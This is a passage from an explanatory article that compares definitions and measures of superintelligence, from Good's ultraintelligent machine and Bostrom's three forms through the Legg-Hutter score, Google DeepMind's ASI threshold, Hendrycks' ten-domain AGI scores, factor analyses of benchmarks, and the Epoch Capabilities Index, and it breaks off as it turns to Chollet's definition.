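# Competing definitions of superintelligence and what each one measures

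## What the word superintelligence means and what a definition must settle

Superintelligence usually means a hypothetical intellect that far outperforms people at almost all intellectual work. Most writing about it concerns artificial intelligence (AI), although the best-known definitions would also cover an enhanced human brain or a network of computers. Those definitions compare a system's performance with people's. Rival accounts focus instead on how fast a system learns, how well it combines different ways of reasoning, how it reconciles conflicting perspectives, how a group organises its members, or how an agent fares among others who respond to it. Governments and companies also use the word in official documents for their own purposes.

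Three terms from AI research recur in these disputes. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare systems. Capability is what a system can do on a given task under stated conditions. Scale is the amount of computation, data and parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) that go into a system.

### Good's machine and Bostrom's three forms

The British statistician I. J. Good gave an early definition under a different name in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Good argued that because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can. Those machines could design better ones still, and this "intelligence explosion" would leave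 human intelligence far behind.

Good's argument for an intelligence explosion requires a machine to surpass humans at only one intellectual activity, designing machines. A machine that did this better than every engineer but was very bad at history and conversation would still satisfy the premise. The argument therefore doesn't depend on the breadth of Good's definition, and a system could set off an explosion, if one is possible, before it met his definition of ultraintelligent.

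Good added that such a machine would be the last invention people need to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control", though his definition does not require docility. He put the machine's value at perhaps a "megakeynes", a million times what another writer had estimated the economist J. M. Keynes was worth to the world, but said it was uncertain whether that value would be positive or negative.

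The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the modern word its standard meaning, in stages. *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (Bostrom, 1998) describes an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field". Bostrom's examples of these fields are social skills, wisdom and creative work in science. The definition leaves open whether the intellect is conscious and what it runs on, which could be a digital computer or cultured brain tissue. It excludes companies and the scientific community. Bostrom granted that they do things no individual can, but argued that they are not intellects and that in many fields they do worse than a single brain. For example, nobody can hold a real-time conversation with "the scientific community".

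In an email in August of the same year, Bostrom (1998, *FAQ*) replaced "much smarter than" with "greatly outperforms". This small change is useful because we can observe performance but only infer smartness. His 2014 book *Superintelligence: Paths, Dangers, Strategies* also uses performance, defining a superintelligence as an intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest. This is what the word means when used without qualification. The definition no longer mentions the "best human brains", and "of interest" lets whoever applies it decide which domains count.

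The book also separates three forms, each of which has an entry on the Effective Altruism Forum's wiki. Pablo's *Speed superintelligence* describes one form, a system that can do what a typical human mind can do, but much faster. The reading guide *Superintelligence 5* explains that the outside world would seem very slow to such a mind, which might cope by being very small or by living in a virtual environment.

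A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects. The EA Forum's *collective superintelligence* entry requires its overall performance across many very general domains to vastly outstrip that of any current cognitive system. It does best on work that divides into parallel parts, and adding members or organising them better improves it. The remaining form, quality superintelligence, is defined by Pablo and Leo in *Quality superintelligence* as a system at least as fast as a typical human mind and "qualitatively much more intelligent". Such a system could do intellectual tasks that people in practice cannot.

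Speed and quality superintelligence are compared with a typical human mind, while a collective superintelligence must outperform every existing cognitive system, including today's organisations. Under a lower standard, such as outperforming a single scientist, today's scientific community might already count as superintelligent. Whether any group should count is still disputed.

### Four choices

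Every definition of superintelligence has to settle four things: the comparison class (the people or groups the system is compared with), the range of tasks, the margin by which the system must outperform that class, and the quantity measured. That quantity may be task performance, learning, internal organisation or the joint outcome of several agents.

| Account | Comparison class | Range of tasks | Margin | Quantity scored |
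|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good, 1965 | Any one person, however clever | All intellectual activities | Far surpasses | Performance |
| Bostrom, 1998 | The best human brains | Practically every field | Much smarter, or greatly outperforms | Performance |
| Bostrom, 2014 | Humans, without saying which | Virtually all domains of interest | Greatly exceeds | Performance |
| Speed form | A typical human mind | Whatever such a mind can do | Much faster | Time taken |
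| Collective form | Any current cognitive system | Many very general domains | Vastly outstrips | Joint performance |
| Quality form | A typical human mind | Not stated | Qualitatively much more intelligent, and no slower | Tasks within reach |

Two hard cases show how much these settings affect what counts as superintelligence. The first is AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting a protein's three-dimensional shape from its amino acid sequence. The second is an imaginary computer emulation of an average person's brain that runs a thousand times faster than the original, so it does a year of thinking in a little under nine hours.

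A definition must settle whom or what the system is compared with. No biochemist can work out the folded shape of a long amino-acid sequence by thought alone, so AlphaFold is far ahead of an unaided expert. A laboratory with X-ray equipment can measure the shape, and researchers check AlphaFold's predictions against such measurements. AlphaFold is quicker and cheaper than the laboratory, but not more reliable. The emulation beats a median adult at any task with a deadline. It is unclear whether it beats the best mathematician alive, since a thousand years of study might or might not lead an average mind to a proof that a gifted one finds in a week. It probably loses to a company of 100,000 people, because it has roughly the working time of a thousand average employees and only one person's range of ideas.

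AlphaFold is too narrow to count as superintelligent under Good's definition or any of Bostrom's. It only predicts protein structures, so the word could apply to it only in the sense of superintelligence "in a domain". The emulation has the breadth of an average person, but Good's "all the intellectual activities" includes many that an average person cannot do at any speed.

A definition must settle by how much a superintelligence has to outperform people. Yudkowsky's 2016 AI Alignment Forum entry *Superintelligent* grades performance within a domain as subhuman, par-human, weakly superhuman (better than all people most of the time, and than most people all of the time), strongly superhuman (better than everyone by a significant margin), or optimal (impossible to improve on). It defines a superintelligence as strongly superhuman or at least optimal in every cognitive domain. The definition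 includes optimal performance because some tasks leave no room to far surpass people. A careful child can always draw at tic-tac-toe, for example, so if Good's "all" is read literally, no ultraintelligent machine could ever exist.

How well the emulation performs relative to humans depends on how much time the test allows. It is strongly superhuman in a timed examination but only average in an untimed quiz on world capitals, because more thinking does not supply a fact the emulated person never learned. A usable definition has to set a threshold somewhere on such a scale, as Google DeepMind did with its own threshold in 2026.

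The choice of what to score can reverse the verdict on a system. AlphaFold scores very high on performance at its task and zero on ability to learn an unrelated one. The emulation learns a thousand times faster than its original when measured in hours, but it needs just as many examples. Even the advantage in hours shrinks when learning requires a laboratory experiment or a talk with ordinary people, because these don't speed up with the emulation. On internal organisation, the emulation only matches an average brain's integration of memory, language and judgement. On joint outcomes, its score is uncertain, because having far more time to think between moves in a negotiation may or may not bring a better agreement.

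So the emulation is a speed superintelligence by construction, but not a quality superintelligence. Whether it meets Bostrom's general definition depends on whether "cognitive performance" includes how long a result takes, which the definition does not specify.

### The Legg-Hutter score

In *Universal Intelligence*, Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter (2007) sought an absolute measure of intelligence that did not use humans as the standard. They pointed out that an IQ ranks a person within a population, which makes little sense for machines, whose performance might differ by many orders of magnitude and whose population changes with every advance in technology. From ten definitions by psychologists, they took what seemed common to all, a capacity to succeed at goals in surroundings not fully known beforehand, and defined intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments.

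The formal version replaces each of those words with a mathematical object. An agent, written π, is any rule that takes the history so far and picks the next action. An environment, μ, is any computable rule that takes the same history and gives the probabilities of the next observation and the next reward. Agent and environment take turns. Rewards stand in for goals, and Legg and Hutter admit only environments whose total reward can never exceed 1. V(π, μ) is the total reward that agent π can expect in environment μ. The score is then

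Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

where the sum runs over all such environments. K(μ) is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that describes the environment on a fixed reference computer. A string of a trillion zeros has a low K, because a short loop prints it; a long random string has no description much shorter than itself. Each extra bit halves an environment's weight.

Some weighting is unavoidable, because infinitely many environments cannot all have the same positive weight in a finite total. Legg and Hutter give simpler environments more weight, citing Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the data. For example, people asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8 answer 10. A fourth-degree polynomial also fits those numbers and gives 58, but that answer would be marked wrong on an intelligence test.

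A toy case with only two environments shows the effect of the weights. The simple environment has K = 2 and the complex one has K = 5, so their weights are 1/4 and 1/32. Agent A earns 0.9 in the simple environment and 0.1 in the complex one, while Agent B earns 0.5 and 1.0 respectively.

- Agent A scores 0.9 × 1/4 + 0.1 × 1/32 = 0.228.
- Agent B scores 0.5 × 1/4 + 1.0 × 1/32 = 0.156.

A plain average would have put B ahead, at 0.75 against 0.5. The ranking depends on the weights, which depend in part on the reference computer. If another computer gave the same two environments K = 3 and K = 4, A would score 0.119 and B 0.125, so B would rank first. Legg and Hutter reply that changing the reference computer lengthens a shortest program by at most a fixed number of bits, which they expect to be small for any reasonable choice. But in a comparison this close, raising one K by a bit and lowering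 the other by a bit is enough to change the ranking.

Specialized systems score badly on Legg and Hutter's measure. Their example is Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, which has a very high expected reward in chess but a low overall score, because chess carries a small weight and the machine gets almost nothing elsewhere. A crude program that keeps a table of which action was rewarded after which observation would outscore it. By the same reasoning, AlphaFold would rank near the bottom.

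The formula doesn't measure time, and the environment waits for each action. A person and an emulation of that person running a thousand times faster, which is Bostrom's speed form of superintelligence, would therefore choose the same actions and receive the same score. It is unclear how high that score would be. Legg and Hutter suspected that people might not do especially well compared with some learning algorithms, since much of the brain is set up to process input from human sense organs.

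AIXI, a theoretical agent devised by Hutter, has the highest score on the scale. It weighs every computable environment by its simplicity and the evidence so far, then picks the action with the greatest expected reward. Legg and Hutter call it a super intelligent agent. But the scale has no threshold below its maximum, so deciding which scores count as superintelligent would again require a comparison class and a margin.

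No one can compute the score, because no procedure finds the shortest program for every environment. K is therefore uncomputable in general, and so is AIXI. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, describe the measure as only asymptotically computable and accept that turning it into a practical test is not straightforward. A more basic disagreement concerns the weights. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) endorses the link between intelligence and good decisions in many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. If that objection holds, the formula needs different weights, which might change how it ranks agents.

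### Definition, test, cause and goal

Papers about superintelligence often confuse definitions, tests, causes and goals. A definition states the condition a system must meet to count as superintelligent. A test is a procedure that gives evidence of whether a system meets that condition. A cause is something that might produce such a system, and a goal is something its builders want it to be or do.

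Legg and Hutter use randomness to explain how a definition differs from a test. Mathematicians call an infinite sequence random when it has no significant regularity. In practice they check for a long list of regularities, and a sequence can pass every check while containing a pattern nobody looked for. If they defined randomness as passing those checks, someone could construct a perfectly regular sequence that counted as random. Defining intelligence by a benchmark carries the same risk. Legg and Hutter observe that a machine assembled from special routines for number series, shape puzzles and verbal analogies might get a respectable IQ score and be nearly useless at anything else. The psychologist Edwin Boring held instead that intelligence is whatever intelligence tests measure, which removes the gap between definition and test but leaves no standard for judging the test.

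Causes of intelligence are easier to mistake for definitions of it, because researchers often work on the causes. Good expected the first ultraintelligent machine to contain a vast artificial neural network and to be "ultraparallel", with very many parts working at once. He then conceded that this parallelism might not be essential, which makes sense only if it was never part of his definition. Elsewhere in the paper he cited a report that a whale's brain has about three times as many neurons as a human's, and joked that some whales might be ultraintelligent. Neurons are a possible cause of intelligence, but counting them does not show what a whale can do. Scale in present-day AI is likewise a possible cause of intelligence and does not define it. Legg and Hutter deliberately separate causes from the definition. They treat intelligence as the effect of capacities such as planning and abstraction,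 and allow that other capacities, including some that people lack, could also produce it.

Imagining a system without a proposed feature often shows whether that feature is part of the definition of superintelligence. Suppose a machine outperformed every expert in every field but did not reason in several different ways, or did not reconcile conflicting viewpoints. If an author would still call it superintelligent, the missing feature is a cause or a goal. Otherwise, the feature is part of the author's definition, which then differs from Bostrom's. Good's docility is a goal by this test, because a machine that surpassed everyone but did not explain how to control it would still be ultraintelligent, even though Good would have had every reason not to want it built.

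## Outperforming people at nearly everything

Bostrom's definition requires a superintelligence to exceed people in virtually all domains of interest, so breadth is part of the definition. Besides choosing a comparison class and a margin, anyone who applies it has to decide how many domains are enough and whether strength in one can make up for weakness in another. Much of the work on these decisions concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually a system about as capable as a person at most mental work, in which superintelligence is further along the same scale.

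### How high to set the bar

*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) describes an artificial superintelligence (ASI) as a general system with superhuman abilities across virtually all tasks and domains of human interest. It sets the bar at the level of an entire research field. Roughly, an ASI should reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with the technology and textbooks of 2010, and it should finish at least ten times faster.

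For a group of 20,000 experts, that is 200,000 years of expert work, which the system has to outdo in one year. The emulated brain from the previous section does a thousand years of thinking per year, so it falls far short. Genewein and colleagues also rule out AlphaFold by name.

Specifying a date keeps the standard fixed. People with better tools can do more, so a standard that compares machines with "humans" rises as technology improves. In the extreme case, people could match any ASI by building one and giving it the problem. Genewein and colleagues assume that experts with 2010 technology could not do that in ten years. They also define the group's performance as the best that a large, well-organised pool of people could achieve, whether through a team of the ideal size or its best member. Without that rule, a machine could win at chess because a committee of thousands plays badly.

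Nobody can assemble this group, so the definition can't be tested directly, but historical cases can serve as rough substitutes. If a field of about that size failed to solve a problem in a decade and a machine solved it in a year, the machine would meet the definition for that problem. Showing that it does so for virtually all tasks would take many such cases from very different fields. The speed requirement also needs exceptions, because a system that can't reliably simulate patients would have to wait ten years to learn how a drug affects them over that time. Genewein and colleagues deliberately keep the description coarse because they see intelligence as a continuum on which a large gap between AGI and ASI matters more than the exact position of either.

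They also consider a "human obsolescence" definition, under which a system is an ASI when it performs virtually as well alone as it does with the help of a large group of people. This definition doesn't require choosing a date or a number of people. Chess shows how it differs from beating people. A computer beat the world champion in 1997, but for some years after that, a strong player working with a computer could beat a computer alone, so people still had something to add.

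Genewein and colleagues reject this version partly because it sets a higher threshold, possibly a much higher one. People with powerful AI tools might keep contributing long after machines had outperformed every unaided group. Genewein and colleagues also think this version could mislead readers about people's role, since someone would still have to use the system to produce things that people find worthwhile, even if nobody could improve its thinking. This second objection applies more to the name than to the condition, which concerns only performance and would work as well under a neutral label.

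*Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), an earlier Google DeepMind proposal, compares systems with individuals. It sorts systems by performance and by whether they are narrow or general. An "emerging" system equals or slightly beats an unskilled person. A "competent" one reaches the 50th percentile of skilled adults, an "expert" one the 90th and a "virtuoso" one the 99th. The top level, as reproduced in *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024), requires a system to outperform 100% of humans. AlphaFold is listed at that level as a narrow system. The general category at that level is labelled ASI and has no examples yet.

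The percentiles cover only people who have the skill. A system with poor Hungarian reads it better than the world's median adult, who reads none, but Morris and colleagues would compare the system with people who know the language. Their rule for generality is looser, because a system earns a level by reaching it on most cognitive tasks. Read literally, this rule would give the top rating to a system that beat everyone at 60% of tasks and was hopeless at the rest. Bostrom's "virtually all" would exclude that system. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reports a related criticism by Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel, who object to the two-way split between narrow and general and propose five levels of generality.

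The top level also requires much less than Genewein and colleagues do. A system slightly better than the best individual in every field would reach it but could still do worse than a well-run laboratory. *Keep the Future Human* (2023) also uses groups as a benchmark, describing superintelligence as able to perform intellectual feats that no person or collection of people can. Chess engines would meet that condition on its own, since no team of people can match the best ones. The breadth comes from another part of the essay's description, in which many AGIs, each far more capable than the top human expert, work together at 100 times human speed.

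### Ten domains and one score

In *A Definition of AGI* (2025), Hendrycks, Song and colleagues specify the tasks in much more detail, though for a lower target. They define AGI as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and strong as a well-educated adult's. To measure this, they use Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a map of human mental abilities that psychologists derived from about a century of test results. They score each of ten broad abilities out of 10 and treat a total of 100 as AGI. They published scores for two OpenAI models.

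| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

GPT-5 more than doubled GPT-4's total, but neither model scored anything for storing new long-term memories. Hendrycks and colleagues' official page still listed only these two models in August 2026. In *Do we already have AGI?*, the writer Benjamin Todd guessed that the later GPT-5.4 would do better, especially on memory, if it had a good harness (the software around a model that manages its memory, tools and attempts). He doubted that it would reach 100% in every domain.

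Because Hendrycks and colleagues fixed the ten domains in advance, a system can't pass by excelling on a convenient subset. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) counts this as a strength but points out that the definition doesn't require skills to transfer to unfamiliar conditions and leaves open whether a system that performs only when prompted qualifies.

The choice of domains is still debatable. According to *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026), the psychologist Kevin McGrew listed sixteen broad abilities, and Hendrycks and colleagues left out six physical or sensory ones. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) draws on the same theory but gives half the weight of its generality score to sensorimotor tasks:

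Generality = 0.5 × average cognitive score + 0.5 × sensorimotor score

A system that could do every mental task but had no body would score 50% on this measure and 100% on the one by Hendrycks and colleagues. The scores differ only because this measure counts moving around as part of intelligence.

The equal weights have also drawn criticism. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, imagines a system that scores 90% on speed and zero on long-term memory storage. Its speed adds nine points to its total, although it is doubtful whether a system that can't retain anything new is generally intelligent at all. This objection applies only to partial scores. A total of 100% requires full marks in all ten domains, so any other positive weights would identify the same systems as AGI and change only how close the rest appear to be.

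Because of the ten-point ceilings, the score also can't distinguish an AGI from a superintelligence. A system that outperformed every mathematician would get the same 10 points as one that could do arithmetic, algebra, geometry, probability and calculus as well as an educated adult. Hendrycks and colleagues intend this, since they want to measure human-level AI, not the combined knowledge of all educated people.

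*An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (Chojecki, 2025) extends the levels beyond AGI. The name refers to the astronomer Nikolai Kardashev, who ranked civilisations by the energy they use. The Autonomous AI (AAI) scale runs from AAI-0 (fixed automation) through AAI-4 (AGI) to AAI-5 (superintelligence). Chojecki scores systems on ten axes, including planning, memory, tool use, embodiment and economic throughput. The score on each axis is (r − L) / (U − L), where r is the raw result, L is a strong existing baseline and U is a target such as an expert team's performance. Scores below 0 are set to 0, and scores above 1 are set to 1.

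The index combines the axes using a weighted geometric mean, which multiplies the scores together and then takes a root. One score near zero therefore lowers the index much more than it would lower an ordinary average. A system that solved every open problem in mathematics but controlled no body would score zero on embodiment and therefore zero overall, unless the weights or a minimum score prevented it.

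Since each axis stops at 1, the index can't show how far a system has gone beyond an expert team. For AAI-5, Chojecki uses a margin over human performance and coverage, the share of task families in which the system achieves that margin. He also proves that an AAI-3 agent eventually becomes an AAI-5 agent under certain conditions, chiefly that it improves itself fast enough. The theorem describes a possible cause of superintelligence, but its importance depends mostly on whether any real system would meet the conditions, which a proof cannot establish.

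### When strengths offset weaknesses

The rule for combining scores across domains can greatly affect the result. Suppose, for example, that the best human group scores 1 in each of ten domains. System A scores 3.0 in nine and 0.1 in the tenth, while System B scores 1.2 in all ten.

| Rule | System A | System B | Higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 2.71 | 1.2 | A |
| Geometric mean | 2.14 | 1.2 | A |
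| Mean, with each score capped at 1 | 0.91 | 1.0 | B |
| Minimum | 0.1 | 1.2 | B |
| Coverage: share of domains above 1 | 9/10 | 10/10 | B |
| Coverage: share of domains at 1.5 or more | 9/10 | 0/10 | A |

Even the geometric mean, which is supposed to penalize imbalance, puts system A far ahead, because nine scores of 3 outweigh a single 0.1. Capping the scores at human level, as Hendrycks and colleagues do, reverses the order. Coverage can favor either system, depending on the margin, because system B covers everything at margins up to 1.2 and nothing above that.

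The right rule depends on how many domains each task needs. If each task needs only one domain, A outperforms people on nine tasks out of ten and the mean describes its value fairly well. If every task needs all ten domains, A fails at all of them and the minimum is the better guide. Real work is somewhere between these cases. For example, a system that can't store new memories can prove a theorem in one sitting but might struggle to run a laboratory for a year.

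Statements such as "three times the best human group" also need a common scale with a real zero and equal units, which most tests don't provide. If a group answers 90% of questions correctly and a system answers 99%, the system gives 1.1 times as many correct answers but makes only a tenth as many errors. It therefore meets a margin of three if performance is measured by errors, but not if it is measured by correct answers. Comparing a ratio in mathematics with a ratio in negotiation is harder still, because there is no standard for how much negotiation equals a given amount of mathematics.

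Some definitions require less detailed measurement. *Exploring the Constraints on Artificial General Intelligence* (2022) calls an AGI superhuman if it outperforms a representative human player in at least one game, that player outperforms it in none, and experts judge its strategy in each game to be no worse than average. The comparisons with the player require only a ranking within each game, so no one has to choose units. But the definition sets no minimum margin. A system that beat people slightly at draughts and tied with them at everything else could qualify, which is a much weaker standard than Bostrom's "greatly exceeds".

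Todd reports another definition from AI Futures, a forecasting group. It requires the gap between an ASI and the best humans to be twice the gap between the best humans and the median professional, at virtually all cognitive tasks. Because the rule compares gaps, it doesn't need a scale with a true zero, but it does need one with equal units. If the median professional has a chess rating of 2,500 and the best player has 2,850, an ASI would have to reach 3,550. If the median professional gets 40% on an examination and the best person gets 70%, an ASI would have to score 130%. The rule can therefore be applied to chess, where ratings can keep rising, but not to a test whose maximum score is that close to what people achieve.

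Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, treats the combining rule as something to vary and not as a fixed choice. He argues that general intelligence requires adequate competence in every essential domain, and that an ordinary average hides serious gaps. His tool is the generalised mean of n domain scores, s₁ to sₙ:

M(p) = ((s₁^p + s₂^p + … + sₙ^p) / n)^(1/p)

The exponent p controls how far strengths can offset weaknesses. At p = 1 the formula is the ordinary mean, at p = 0 it becomes the geometric mean, and as p falls towards minus infinity it approaches the lowest score. For systems A and B, the order changes at a p of about −0.65. Fourati averages M(p) over all values of p from −1 to 1. On the ten domains of Hendrycks and colleagues, this reduces GPT-4's score from 27% to 7% and GPT-5's from 58% to 24%. (Fourati gives GPT-5's ordinary mean as 58%, although the published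 domain scores add up to 57%.)

GPT-5 scored zero for memory storage, which makes M(p) zero for every p of zero or below. Fourati therefore replaces a zero with a millionth of full marks and gets a geometric mean of 16%. Replacing it with 1% instead would raise the geometric mean to about 39% and the overall score from 24% to about 36%. The overall score therefore depends heavily on a convention, because when a model fails every item in a domain, nobody can tell from the results whether its ability there is a millionth or a hundredth of full marks.

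Fourati also finds it encouraging that 24% is closer than 58% to GPT-5's scores of roughly 10% to 18% on ARC-AGI-2, a benchmark of abstract puzzles. But percentages on unrelated tests can be close by coincidence, and his 24% would change if he chose a different floor. His comparison across values of p is a stronger argument, because it shows that GPT-5's apparent progress towards AGI depends on allowing strengths to offset gaps.

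### One ability or many

Combining domains makes more sense if they all reflect one underlying ability. Psychologists have argued about this since 1904, when Charles Spearman noticed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. He attributed this pattern to a general intelligence, g. Principal component analysis, a standard way to look for such a pattern, finds the weighted sum of test scores that reproduces as much of their variation as possible. This sum, called the first component, typically accounts for 40% to 60% of the variation in human test results.

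Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, did the same with AI models in place of people. He collected scores for 39 models, released between February 2019 and December 2025, on 14 benchmarks, though 58% of the entries were missing. He had complete results for 19 models on five benchmarks, covering general knowledge, school arithmetic, competition mathematics, programming and graduate-level science. The first component explained 90% of the variation. Much of this could reflect newer models being better at everything, so he also removed the trend over time, which lowered the figure to 77%.

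Krakauer compares this with an earlier analysis by David Ilić and Gilles Gignac, who examined a much larger sample of 591 models on 12 benchmarks and found a common factor that accounted for about 66% of the variation. They interpreted their results more cautiously, concluding that the scores show achievement, meaning what a system has acquired. They found little evidence of fluid intelligence, the ability to reason about unfamiliar problems.

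The psychologist Godfrey Thomson showed in 1916 that tests can produce the same pattern just by drawing on overlapping skills, so neither result establishes a single ability. If each test draws on a random 90 of 100 unrelated skills, any two tests share about 81 skills, and their scores correlate at about 0.9. With five such tests, the first component explains about 92% of the variation, slightly more than in Krakauer's data, although no general ability exists in the example.

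AI models' scores could also be correlated for other reasons. Krakauer points out that most models learned from overlapping collections of internet text, and that companies design each model to improve on the last and tune models to well-known benchmarks. In addition, a component analysis detects only differences between systems. GPT-4 and GPT-5 both scored zero on long-term memory storage, so comparing the two would show no variation there and would miss the most serious gap in both.

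AI models' scores in different domains can be correlated even if each model has an uneven profile, with scores far above human level in some domains and below it in others. *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026) found that the AI systems it assessed had profiles of broadly the same shape but at different overall levels. Their strongest estimated capabilities included language, social cognition and memory for facts, and their weakest included planning actions and keeping track of objects out of sight. If every model improves along roughly the same profile, a single score can rank the models well but give little evidence of whether any of them exceeds people in virtually all domains.

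Krakauer thinks AI is becoming less unified. On four benchmarks, the first component explained 92% of the variation among models from 2023 and early 2024, but only 64% among those released after September 2024. The later group contained just four models, which he accepts is too few to confirm a change. When he instead added models to the sample one at a time, the figure stayed above 90%.

He also reports that after he removed the first component from the five-benchmark data, seven of the ten remaining correlations were negative, with a mean of −0.24. He reads this as a sign of specialised abilities that the general factor had concealed. But removing the component produces negative correlations by itself. When all five benchmarks contribute almost equally to the component, as they did here, each model's remainders must add up to nearly zero, and five equally variable quantities that add up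 to zero have an average correlation of −0.25. Competition mathematics still correlated positively with graduate science, and school arithmetic with programming, which is more informative, but with 19 models even this pattern is tentative.

If intelligence has many dimensions, two systems might each be ahead on some of them, and it would make no sense to ask which is more intelligent overall. This is a problem for any definition that relies on a single score. It is less of a problem for Bostrom's definition, which can be applied one domain at a time, but someone still has to decide where one domain ends and the next begins.

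The philosopher David Chalmers argued in *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* (2010) that the case for an intelligence explosion needs only some capacity G, rather than a single scale of intelligence, as long as an increase in G brings a matching increase in the ability to create systems with more G. If another capacity we care about, H, tends to rise with G, the explosion raises H too. For example, G could be the ability to design AI systems, and H could be the ability to make scientific discoveries or plan strategically.

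This reply defends Good's argument better than it defends a definition by breadth. An explosion in G would produce a superintelligence in Bostrom's sense only if nearly every capacity rose with G. The factor analyses provide some support for this, since scores on the tested benchmarks have risen together. But people chose what to improve in the tested systems, and they improved many things at once. A system that redesigned itself to get better at designing AI might leave its other abilities unchanged.

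The Legg-Hutter score gives every agent a single number, but only after someone chooses a reference machine. In the previous section's toy case, changing the machine reversed the ranking of two agents. Genewein and colleagues use the score as a formal background for their continuum and say they don't mean it literally. A more modest option is to report two numbers. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) lists a proposal that separates generality, which concerns how the tasks a system can solve are distributed, from capability, the average difficulty it can reach. System A would then rank higher on one and system B on the other, without the need for an overall ranking.

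### Saturated tests and the Epoch index

A benchmark is saturated when the best systems score so close to the maximum that it no longer separates them. FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems from the research institute Epoch AI, shows how fast this can happen even at research level. When its hardest tier, Tier 4, launched in July 2025, the best AI system solved about 5% of the problems. After finding errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems, Epoch AI released a corrected edition in June 2026, with 43 problems in Tier 4. By September, as QbitAI (2026) reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on the corrected tier. It then solved the last problem that no AI system had solved, and Epoch AI declared the tier saturated.

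This is strong evidence of skill in one domain, but it can't show the margin that Bostrom's definition requires, because a system barely able to solve all 43 problems would get the same score as one that solved them easily. Any benchmark with an answer key is also limited, because someone usually has to know the answers before the test begins. Such a test can show that a system is faster than people or covers more fields than any one mathematician, but it can't easily show that the system can solve problems that no group of people could.

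Open problems have no such ceiling. Genewein and colleagues cite OpenAI's announced proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, and hundreds of mathematical manuscripts that an OpenAI model produced in a single batch. If checking confirms these results, they will be more direct evidence of the margin than any benchmark score, but only in mathematics.

Epoch AI combines many benchmarks in its Epoch Capabilities Index. The index estimates each benchmark's difficulty and each model's capability at the same time, much as a chess rating estimates players' strength from games against different opponents. It can therefore compare two models even if they have no benchmarks in common. When one benchmark saturates, harder ones can still separate the newest models. GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025, Gemini 3 Pro scored 153.1 that November, Claude Fable 5 scored 162.5 in June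 2026, and GPT-6 Astra scored 167 that September.

The index is good at showing progress over a year but much less good at ranking models with similar scores. Claude Fable 5 was less than one point ahead of GPT-5.5 Pro, whose estimated range is 159.0 to 164.9. In Epoch AI's table of individual models, GPT-5.4 has a wider range, from 153.7 to 163.8. But even the lower end of Claude Fable 5's range, 159.3, is well above GPT-5's 150.

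The numbers have no natural zero, so a model at 165 is not 10% more capable than one at 150. The index also has no score for an expert or a research field, so no value on it marks the start of superintelligence. It assumes that one number describes a model well enough, which the factor analyses leave unsettled. A model that improved greatly at programming and not at all at keeping track of objects could rise on the index if the benchmarks contained more programming than object tracking.

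### Danger before breadth

A system can become dangerous in one domain long before it outperforms people in nearly all of them. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* classified GPT-6 Astra as the company's first model to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in its risk framework. About seven months earlier, in February, GPT-5.3-Codex had become the first model OpenAI treated as "High", the level below. OpenAI began releasing Astra to selected customers two days after the classification. It restricted the full cyber capabilities to a small group of testers, and the public version refuses advanced cyber requests.

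Astra met none of the broad definitions discussed here when it received this classification. Genewein and colleagues' revised report, which is recent enough to cite OpenAI's October mathematical manuscripts, still describes current models as superhuman in many respects but not general enough to be AGI. A government that waited for a model to reach the report's threshold before requiring precautions would have required none for Astra. The classification is OpenAI's judgement, and another evaluator might draw the line elsewhere. But the reasoning doesn't depend on the exact line, because a tool for breaking into computer networks can do serious harm even if it can't understand music or remember what happened last week.

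Scores that reward balance are especially poor indicators of this kind of risk. Suppose a system scores 50 at hacking, on the scale where the best human group scores 1, and 0.1 in nine other domains. Its coverage would be one in ten and its geometric mean would be 0.19, lower than that of either system in the earlier example, though it might be the most dangerous of the three. The ten abilities that Hendrycks and colleagues test do not include hacking, so a large improvement in it might leave a model's total unchanged.

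## Learning new tasks quickly

The definitions in the previous section measure what a system can do when tested. Other definitions measure how well it learns new tasks. Under these definitions, a chess computer that beats everyone gets no credit unless it can also learn something other than chess.

### Chollet's definition

The best-known version comes from the AI researcher François Chollet, whose *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) defines a system's intelligence as "its skill-acquisition efficiency over a scope of tasks", with respect to priors, experience and generalisation difficulty. Priors are what the system knows or has built in before it starts learning. Experience is the data or practice it then gets. Generalisation difficulty is how much the situations it must handle differ from those it learned from.

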